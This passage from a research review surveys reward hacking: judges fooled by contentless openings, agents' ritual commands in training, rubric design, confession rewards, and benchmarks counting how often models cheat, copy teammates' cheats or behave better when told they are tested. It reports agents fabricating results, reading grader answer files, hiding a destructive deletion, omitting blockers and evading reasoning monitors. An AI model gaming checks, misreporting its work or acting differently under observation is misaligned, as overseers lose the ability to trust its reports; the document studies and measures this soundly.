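These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Of the two untrained Qwen models, the larger did far worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare its own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. They tested this by removing the question from the judge's instructions. The larger model's average error on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero, which fits their explanation. On open-ended reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and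 a judge often needs the question to decide whether two such answers mean the same thing.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors. It lowered the larger model's overall error to 50.9% but raised the smaller model's error on school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%.

For their main repair, the researchers took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o mini, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all incorrect. They added these counterexamples to 160,000 existing examples of judged answers and trained new judges on the combined set. The last two rows of the table separate the effects of the two datasets. Training on the existing examples accounts for most of the improvement, even though their labels came from the same 72-billion-parameter model that had accepted opening phrases as correct answers. The counterexamples removed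 most of the remaining errors, and agreement with human judgements stayed about the same.

Zhao and colleagues tested the new judges on fixed phrases and do not describe a training run that used one of these judges as the reward. A policy in training can try thousands of variations and repeat any that succeed, so passing a fixed test is weaker evidence than remaining reliable throughout a training run. The researchers found more phrases that fooled GPT-4o by searching 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the phrases they already had.

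*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often a judge accepts contentless responses, including bare openings, claims of authority and verdicts wrapped in web-page markup, and then trains a model against the same judge with the same settings. The researchers also control how often the model produces such responses at the start of training. If 4% of its responses use a trick and the judge accepts that trick 10% of the time, training rewards the trick in one response out of 250.

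### Penalties for going through the motions

Judging an agent's intermediate steps gives it more chances to impress the judge. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix software and carry out command-line tasks. The agent first explores the problem and writes a plan. A language model then translates the plan into formal stages in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and specifies what each stage must achieve. Code checks the conditions it can decide, and a judge model decides the rest.

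The researchers reward stages because a reward for the final result alone doesn't distinguish the agent's useful steps from its incorrect or redundant ones. In a comparison run with only the final-result reward, performance on software problems improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to near its starting level by training step 20. The researchers suspect that this reward reinforced some of the agent's faulty steps and so destabilised the training.

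One condition might require repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the fix. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent could meet it by running the same test command several times, misleading the judge without fixing anything. They offer this as a risk that they anticipated when designing the reward. To guard against it, they wrote six rules that code can check, each of which penalises a step of one kind:

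- the third consecutive run of the same command
- a command that does nothing, such as a pause
- a command that only prints fixed text
- a script that only prints fixed text
- a step before the last one that takes no action
- a repeat of a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between

A step that breaks a rule scores −1 on this check, and every other step scores 0. An agent therefore can't accumulate credit by taking many harmless steps, as it could with a bonus for good behaviour. The check also needs no judge, unlike the penalty for unnecessary tool calls in the planted-cue experiment.

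The researchers tested the rules by repeating a 30-step training run without them. This time the agent performed rituals, such as printing fixed text, rereading files and running placeholder commands. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, whereas the agent trained with the rules repeated almost none. The agent trained without the rules solved 49.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with them. The untrained model solved 44.0%, so training helped despite the rituals. This is the best-tested repair among these cases, although the comparison rests on a single pair of short runs.

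The near-absence of rituals is weaker evidence than the higher score, because the researchers counted as rituals the same behaviours that the rules penalise. An agent could avoid the sixth rule's penalty by making a trivial change to a file between two runs of a command. The rules can also penalise sensible work, such as pausing while a server starts.

Each step's reward starts at 1 if the attempt passes the final tests and −1 if it fails. If the checks approve a stage, each step in it gains 0.5 in a passing attempt or 0.2 in a failing one. If they reject the stage, each step loses the same amount. A step that breaks a rule receives this total or −1, whichever is lower.

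| Final tests | Stage | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Approved | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Passed | Rejected | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Failed | Approved | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Failed | Rejected | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty for breaking a rule is large in a successful attempt but small or zero in a failed one, where a ritual that wins the judge's approval still improves the agent's reward. The ritual step gets −1.0 and the other steps in that stage get −0.8, whereas all of them would have received −1.2 if the judge had rejected the stage. The system applies stage rewards and penalties only when none of the attempts at a problem pass or at least 75% do, so this incentive exists on problems the agent can't yet solve. Rituals nevertheless almost vanished in training, perhaps because the agent learned from the successful attempts to avoid them everywhere.

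The judge also makes ordinary mistakes. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, reviewed 5,912 stage rewards and found 4.8% of them wrong. The most common cause was that the judge received only part of a long record. People then checked 180 of the reviewer's decisions, 60 for each of three kinds of annotation, and disagreed with one.

### Rubrics that change during training

Agents that write research reports can exploit a judge in less obvious ways, because a report has many features that usually go with good research. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with rubrics that change as the agent does. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes criteria based on what it finds. At every training step, it then reads the agent's attempts, including their searches, and adds criteria that separate the better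 attempts from the worse ones. Some criteria lower the score of an attempt that shows a particular fault.

Shao and colleagues' example of such a fault is copying retrieved text word for word. One of the system's rewards depends on whether the cited passages support the report's claims, which encourages copying because a copied sentence is always supported by its source. A negative criterion can penalise the copying. They give no figures for how often the agent copied, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure a repair.

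In a small experiment, changing the rubric during training helped reduce an unwanted behavior that had appeared by accident. Researchers trained a model repeatedly on one request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering. The only initial criterion was that the response should mention the first paper on the subject. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code, a known habit of Qwen models. In the run with changing rubrics, the rubric writer added criteria against irrelevant code, and responses containing it became less common than in a run with the fixed criterion. Because the initial rubric left out almost everything, the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it helps a carefully written rubric.

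In the full system, the changing criteria raised average performance by up to two points over fixed criteria based on a web search. The choice among fixed rubrics also mattered. The researchers trained three versions of an intermediate model for 500 steps on scientific questions and tested them on four benchmarks that require long answers.

| Rubric used in training | Scientific literature | Health | Research questions | General research |
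|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Question-specific, written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Question-specific, written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

The general rubric raised the score on the benchmark closest to the training questions and lowered the other three. This would happen if the agent had learned to please the judge, but narrow training data could also cause it, and the question-specific rubrics produced a milder version of the same pattern. Searching before writing criteria makes them more precise, which matters because a report can meet a vague criterion, such as "discusses benchmarks", with a passing mention. Of the criteria written after a search, 56% stated a specific fact that the report should contain, compared with 22% of those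 written from memory.

The system can miss faults because of how it discards criteria. After each step, it removes any added criterion that gave all attempts at a question the same score, because such a criterion can't distinguish them. If every attempt copies its sources, a criterion against copying scores them all alike and is removed. It is also removed once the agent stops copying, so if copying returns, the rubric writer has to identify the problem again. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly criticises changing rubrics for responding only to behaviour the agent has already produced in training. Before training begins, its method simulates an agent exploiting the rubric and repairs the faults this exposes. This depends on the simulated agent finding the same weaknesses as the real one.

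Some of *DR Tulu*'s other rewards still give credit for signs of work. The search reward counts non-blank queries, up to three, whether or not the agent uses the results. The format reward includes credit for having at least one citation and at least one query. The citation reward averages over all claims and gives full marks to a claim that needs no citation and has none. A report with two supported claims and two unsupported ones would score 0.5 on this part, and adding four obvious, uncited statements would raise it to 0.75. The developers used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps of the main run. When they continued one run with it and without it, the results were similar.

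Shao and colleagues also found that the model with the highest training reward did not always score best on outside benchmarks. They suggest that training may have exploited the preferences of the particular judge that supplied the reward, though differences between the training and benchmark questions could also explain the result.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

All of these repairs try to make the reward for the work more accurate. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI's researchers instead added a separate reward for honesty. After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, an account of how far it complied with its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating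 and receives a further reward for admitting it.

The argument is that the agent gains nothing by lying in the confession, because an admission isn't penalized. Telling the truth should also be easier than inventing a false account that gets past the judge, though this might not hold if the judge can't check what the agent did.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke misbehaviour, including reward hacking. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it failed to admit it, so a model that misbehaved in 10% of cases and concealed 44% of those lapses would produce the same number. The training made confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the honesty was present before the training.

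A confession gives developers something to monitor and lets them discard an answer when the model admits a fault, but it does not prevent the misbehaviour. It also works only for faults that the model can recognise. The instructions for ScienceOne AI's model described image operations as optional but encouraged, so a model that never used the tool could truthfully report full compliance. A language model also judges the confession, and an agent might learn that admitting small faults sounds credible whether or not the admissions are true.

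### What each repair demands

A gate withholds one reward until the agent has earned another. The tool-calling reward of Liu and colleagues gates credit for arguments in this way. Gates work well when code can check the condition, but this one doesn't limit how many tools the agent tries. Suppose three tools look equally plausible and the agent can fill in the arguments for each. Choosing one at random earns a third of the full reward on average, while calling all three earns all of it. If one of the tools sends an email or cancels an order, the extra calls could do damage.

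Penalties require the developer to describe the bad behaviour in advance, which is feasible for repeated commands but much harder for a persuasive but shallow report. With changing rubrics, a language model describes the faults instead. It can detect faults that nobody listed, but it may also miss them or write poor criteria. Both methods work only if the fault is visible in the record that the checker receives. An agent's confession can include information about its work that a judge would overlook, but developers still need a way to test whether the confession is true.

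A developer could combine these repairs, using each where its requirements are easiest to meet. For example, the developer might give a bonus for using the tool, like the one in *S1-VL*, only after a correct answer, and penalize repeated crops of the same region. A rubric could score the quality of the explanation. But more components would also mean more interactions to test. In *S1-VL*, the problem came from combining an efficiency score that allowed zero calls with a consistency score that was easier to earn without a crop.

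### Why the published accidents are the obvious ones

These cases can't show how often rewards fail. Papers describe failures that somebody noticed, and usually ones that the developers believe they fixed, because a company has little reason to publish a failure it couldn't repair. Nobody reports how many training runs had no such failures, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

The selection also favours failures that are easy to notice. In one case tool use fell to zero, and in another the responses shrank to a few words. If ScienceOne AI's model had instead learned to make one pointless crop for every question, its tool-use rate would have looked healthy and its reward would have been high. The ritual commands in *Lean4AgenticRL* were harder to notice, and the researchers were able to count them because they had already suspected the problem and written rules to detect it.

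## Tests that offer finished models a shortcut

Tests of finished models can give a failure rate, which published accidents cannot, but the rate covers only cheating in the test, not faults in training. The tester sets a task whose check an agent can pass without doing the task, runs several models on it many times, and counts how often each one takes the shortcut. Counting shortcuts requires some evidence of what the agent did beyond the result of the check.

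*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical scenario in which an agent must prepare data, train a small prediction model, evaluate it, and submit the model with a report of three accuracy figures. The visible check confirms that the report contains three numbers and that the model file exists, but it doesn't open the file. The agent can read the check's code in the same workspace. An honest agent trains the model and reports what it measured. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead made up three plausible figures and saved an empty file under the right name. In its reasoning, it called this "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints." Both submissions pass the visible check. The tester tells them apart by recomputing the figures on data the agent never had, which can't be done with an empty file.

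Other tests cannot be passed honestly. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming problems in which one expected answer in the test file is wrong, so correct code fails and an agent that passes has almost certainly cheated. This makes cheating easy to detect, but the test measures what an agent does when honest work is bound to fail, whereas Thaman's tasks all have an honest solution.

### Detecting the shortcut

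Hidden tests run the agent's code on inputs the agent hasn't seen, so a program that merely hard-codes the expected answers fails. A genuine attempt with a bug fails too, and the tests can't distinguish the two. They also miss an agent that gets the right answer by taking a shortcut. One of Thaman's tasks is to search a large service log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the folder's contents, found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. The answers were correct, so only the record of which files the agent had opened revealed the shortcut.

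Comparing the test files before and after a run is easy and reliably shows whether the agent edited them. It does not detect an agent that reads a leaked answer or writes the expected outputs into its own program.

A judge model can recognise a wider range of shortcuts by reading the code or the log. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked hidden tests, judge models and file comparisons against human review on programming problems. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

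Long logs are much harder to judge. In October 2026 Meta released HackBench, a set of 169 logs from agents doing research autonomously. In 41 of them the agent had cheated of its own accord, and researchers had inserted cheating into the other 128. According to the Chinese news report *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a log contains 264 commands on average and typically only one of them is a cheat, which the judge has to name. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, and six of the eight models scored below 53. These scores are consistent with the *EvilGenie* result, because a short program gives a judge far less to search.

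Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the shortcuts themselves, so detecting their use required no judgement. They placed text games inside a simulated file system that contained either the solution or game code with a bug. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the bug let a larger disk rest on a smaller one. Their code flagged any agent that opened the solution or used the bug. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to realistic command-line tasks.

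Such flags are easy to apply and reproducible, but they cover only the shortcuts the designer thought of. They also count an agent that opens a file out of curiosity, and the games' instructions did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues concede that they can't always establish intent, but they note that some agents acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and that an agent that cheated once almost always cheated again in later games.

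Thaman used fixed rules to detect cheating in the log of each run, then checked the rules by reading 100 runs. Three of the 50 flagged runs were false alarms. None of the 50 unflagged runs contained cheating, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain it. Eight of the 13 models in the benchmark had measured cheating rates below that.

### Cheating when honest work is possible

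Thaman's tasks involve processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up code and reconstructing records from several files. Each model attempted ten versions of each kind of task, along with 35 chains of up to seven steps in which later steps depend on the output of earlier ones. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. The table gives cheating rates for eight of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

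| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions have more data, tighter limits and more decoys, but the same shortcuts. A typical honest success on them took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive alone. Thaman concludes that agents turn to a shortcut when it is simpler than the honest route. The chains fit this explanation less directly, because cheating rose sharply once a chain reached its fifth step, the first whose result the agent cannot check.

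Thaman's most interesting comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated more often on all four kinds of work, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points. Thaman calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with cheating, but says the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. R1-Zero also never received the examples that V3 learned from, so reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or the examples may have suppressed a tendency that both models would otherwise have had.

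Thaman then hardened the environment, which means closing off the shortcuts without changing the task. The changes were to

- vary intermediate outputs at random
- verify each step
- protect the grading files and reject malformed output
- restrict which files the agent could open.

Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The third change alone cut cheating by 41.5%, and the fourth alone by 36.9%. The 13 models' standard rates average 4.6%, so the 6.5% figure presumably covers a different mix of tasks. The unhardened version was a fair baseline, because public benchmarks such as SWE-bench also leave test files where the agent can read them.

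Hardening a test removes a shortcut but is little evidence of whether the agent would take another. When the grader's index was gone, o3 searched the log honestly. During training, though, closing a shortcut also stops the reward from reinforcing its use.

### What raises and lowers the rates

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, an agent must complete several written tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. The agent knows that a loose automatic check will look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the check's code and then wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

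Two of the settings use a counterfactual test. In one, a customer-service agent has to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measure how much more often it withholds the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and the researchers compare how often it hides a colleague's recommendation of a rival email assistant with how often it hides a recommendation of a new assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. The researchers could not detect this kind of gaming from a single conversation, because an agent might forget a link for other reasons. Because they count negative differences as zero, an agent with no bias would get a slightly positive score by chance.

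Every frontier model gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 gamed them most often, and the two Claude models least. To find out what causes this, the researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The rise was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two other models trained this way. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, which may reflect how much of the training consisted of coding.

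Some of the increase in gaming may come from the newer models' greater ability. The earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, and an agent that can't save its answers can't submit a made-up one. The researchers partly allowed for this by choosing settings where gaming takes little skill.

More reasoning during the test had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

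Instructions help, but more in some tests than in others. Telling agents to skip a task they couldn't do cut invented answers in the empty-file setting to below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%. Giving agents a similar option helped less in programming problems with a faulty test. Forbidding the exact shortcut by name nearly eliminated invalid sales, but again had less effect on the programming problems. Developers can only name loopholes they know about. Models also sometimes break such instructions while citing them in their reasoning, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

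### Current models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and lists cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, also lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

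The precision of the low scores depends on the number of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Several scores are not, so some scenarios must have more runs. With only 125 runs, a score of 0.8% would mean one cheating run, and its 95% confidence interval would extend to about 4.4%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

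Gray Swan counts other behavior besides deceiving a scorer. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

An agent can also make unfinished work look finished by leaving something out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one form of this "blocker deception". In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, but they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions. These results suggest that a model can improve on one kind of misbehaviour while getting worse on a related one, and a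 single cheating score would hide this.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

In all of these tests, agents work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on what happens when agents can see one another's work. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it took part in. About 80% used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench. They were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task.

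Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams shared a record of submissions that labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who read that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

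Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

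A cheat in the record both shows an agent how to pass and suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label. When the label marked the acceptance as reversed by an audit, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but most agents copied the cheat even without it. Rejecting bad work also does not undo its influence if other agents can still read it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway.

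Cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record, but mainly within the same conversation. Within it, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without any labels, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents kept the rate on the first problem down to 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when the same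 warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found less evidence that workarounds spread between agents. In each of 140 teams, three agents worked alongside a fourth that had hard-coded an answer and said so in the team chat. Of the 420 agents who could read this message, 332 did, but there was no clear evidence that workarounds spread among them. The test was weak, because these agents posted messages in only 9 teams. Reading a chat message is also different from seeing working code that was accepted into an official record.

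A cheat can spread among agents even if no one planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through the group's shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents began auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

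### Why the rates disagree

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when an accepted cheat was in view. It cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark and, according to a researcher who writes as peralice, about 30% of the time on a benchmark still in development. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on the benchmark in development, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's.

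Part of the explanation is that some tests make it easier to behave well than others. Vaid's instructions named the forbidden behaviour and offered an acceptable way to give up. peralice's environments are honeypots, built to tempt an agent into cheating.

How often a model cheats also depends on the kind of shortcut. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 never opened the planted solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of runs and read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. Averaged over four kinds of shortcut, the 12 models' rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. Each run consisted of three games and counted as a hack if the model cheated in any of them, so these rates are higher than they would be in a test that scores single tasks.

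Studies also report cheating as a share of different totals. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must find a secret string. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of all Cybench logs, including failures. Kouremetis's agents passed 41.5% of their runs and solved the task honestly in 26.1%, so about 15% of all runs passed by cheating, which is still some 50 times NIST's figure. Kouremetis tested newer models and audited all 1,518 runs individually, which may explain much of the remaining difference.

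Prompts also changed these rates but did not end the cheating. Under the strictest prompt, Kouremetis's measure of agents' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and the test. The rates are useful for comparing models within one test, or one model before and after a change. They don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because the tests are deliberately set up to offer a shortcut.

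### When a model recognises the test

A low rate could also mean that the model knew it was in a test. To check this, peralice added one line to the start of a honeypot task, telling the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

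The result may mean that Fable 5.2 behaves better whenever it believes somebody is checking, or that it took the line as a hint about the purpose of the task, much as it would have taken an instruction not to cheat. Trying a sentence of similar length that stressed good conduct without mentioning a test would help distinguish these explanations. peralice calls the work very tentative, and later withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid.

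Other observations make the first reading plausible. Fable 5.2 did exploit the grader on a programming task that was not a honeypot. It did work outside the part of the program that the grader measured and tuned its solution to the test data. It also gave false accounts of some of its honeypot solutions, stating numbers slightly different from those in its code. These accounts were convincing enough that peralice at first thought the graders had flagged honest work by mistake.

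Researchers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few, but companies disclose only part of that reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes a rate of 0.8% harder to interpret, although it doesn't show that the model would cheat more elsewhere.

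### From a shortcut back to a training reward

A high cheating rate doesn't show that a faulty reward taught the model to cheat, because the surroundings of a task can produce most of the cheating in a test, whatever the model's training rewarded. In Vaid's experiments, copies of the same model cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, with no training in between.

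Training presumably affects how a model responds to such surroundings, since Opus 5.5 ignored a cheat that most other models copied. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded similar shortcuts. It may also have taught a general style of persistent problem-solving, in which a grader's source code is one more useful file to read. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming in their settings comes from each, because they have no access to the training environments of frontier models. A developer would need to repair the reward to address the first cause, but gaming from the second could persist even if every reward in training had been accurate.

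A test that finds no cheating is also weak evidence about the reward used in training. The two Claude models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks occasionally cheated on the harder ones, and a developer can use later safety training to suppress a habit without changing the reward that created it.

An outside tester can count how often a finished model writes code for particular test cases, but cannot see whether training rewarded that behaviour. The developer can check its own records. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recount that Anthropic examined this habit in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed it at least partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded the same behaviour.

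## Expert reviews of work that passed automatic checks

An agent can also pass a check without cheating and still produce work that is no use to the person who asked for it. Counting shortcuts, such as edited test files or leaked answers, doesn't detect this problem, so someone who understands the purpose of the task has to examine the result. These reviews are slow and expensive, so their samples are small.

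### Code that passed its tests

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, began such reviews in 2025. For its *Research Update* (2025), staff gave one model 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. They compared its test scores with their own judgement of whether the project could merge each change without substantial extra work. The code often worked but still needed more tests, better formatting or tidier writing.

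METR (2026) then ran a larger review with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts. They judged 296 changes that five models had written to fix 95 faults from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Two maintainers reviewed changes to scikit-learn, one to Sphinx and one to pytest, all widely used Python projects. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

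Maintainers also turn down work that their colleagues would accept. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below test pass rates on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points, and the published figures imply that maintainers accepted about 38% of the agents' passing changes.

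METR also expressed both sets of verdicts as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
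| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

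Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Other rejections were more serious, because the change broke something else or did not fix the reported fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes failed to fix the fault. Claude Opus 4 passed only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on Opus 4 in code quality.

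The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so the pytest gap could reflect the project's standards, that person's strictness, or both.

The most recent model in the review is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved greatly since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They also asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard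 for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Models with high benchmark scores can therefore still fall short of expert standards, but these results don't show how much of current agents' passing code maintainers would merge.

### Research that the original authors rejected

Research has no equivalent of a test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other asked for a way to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments.

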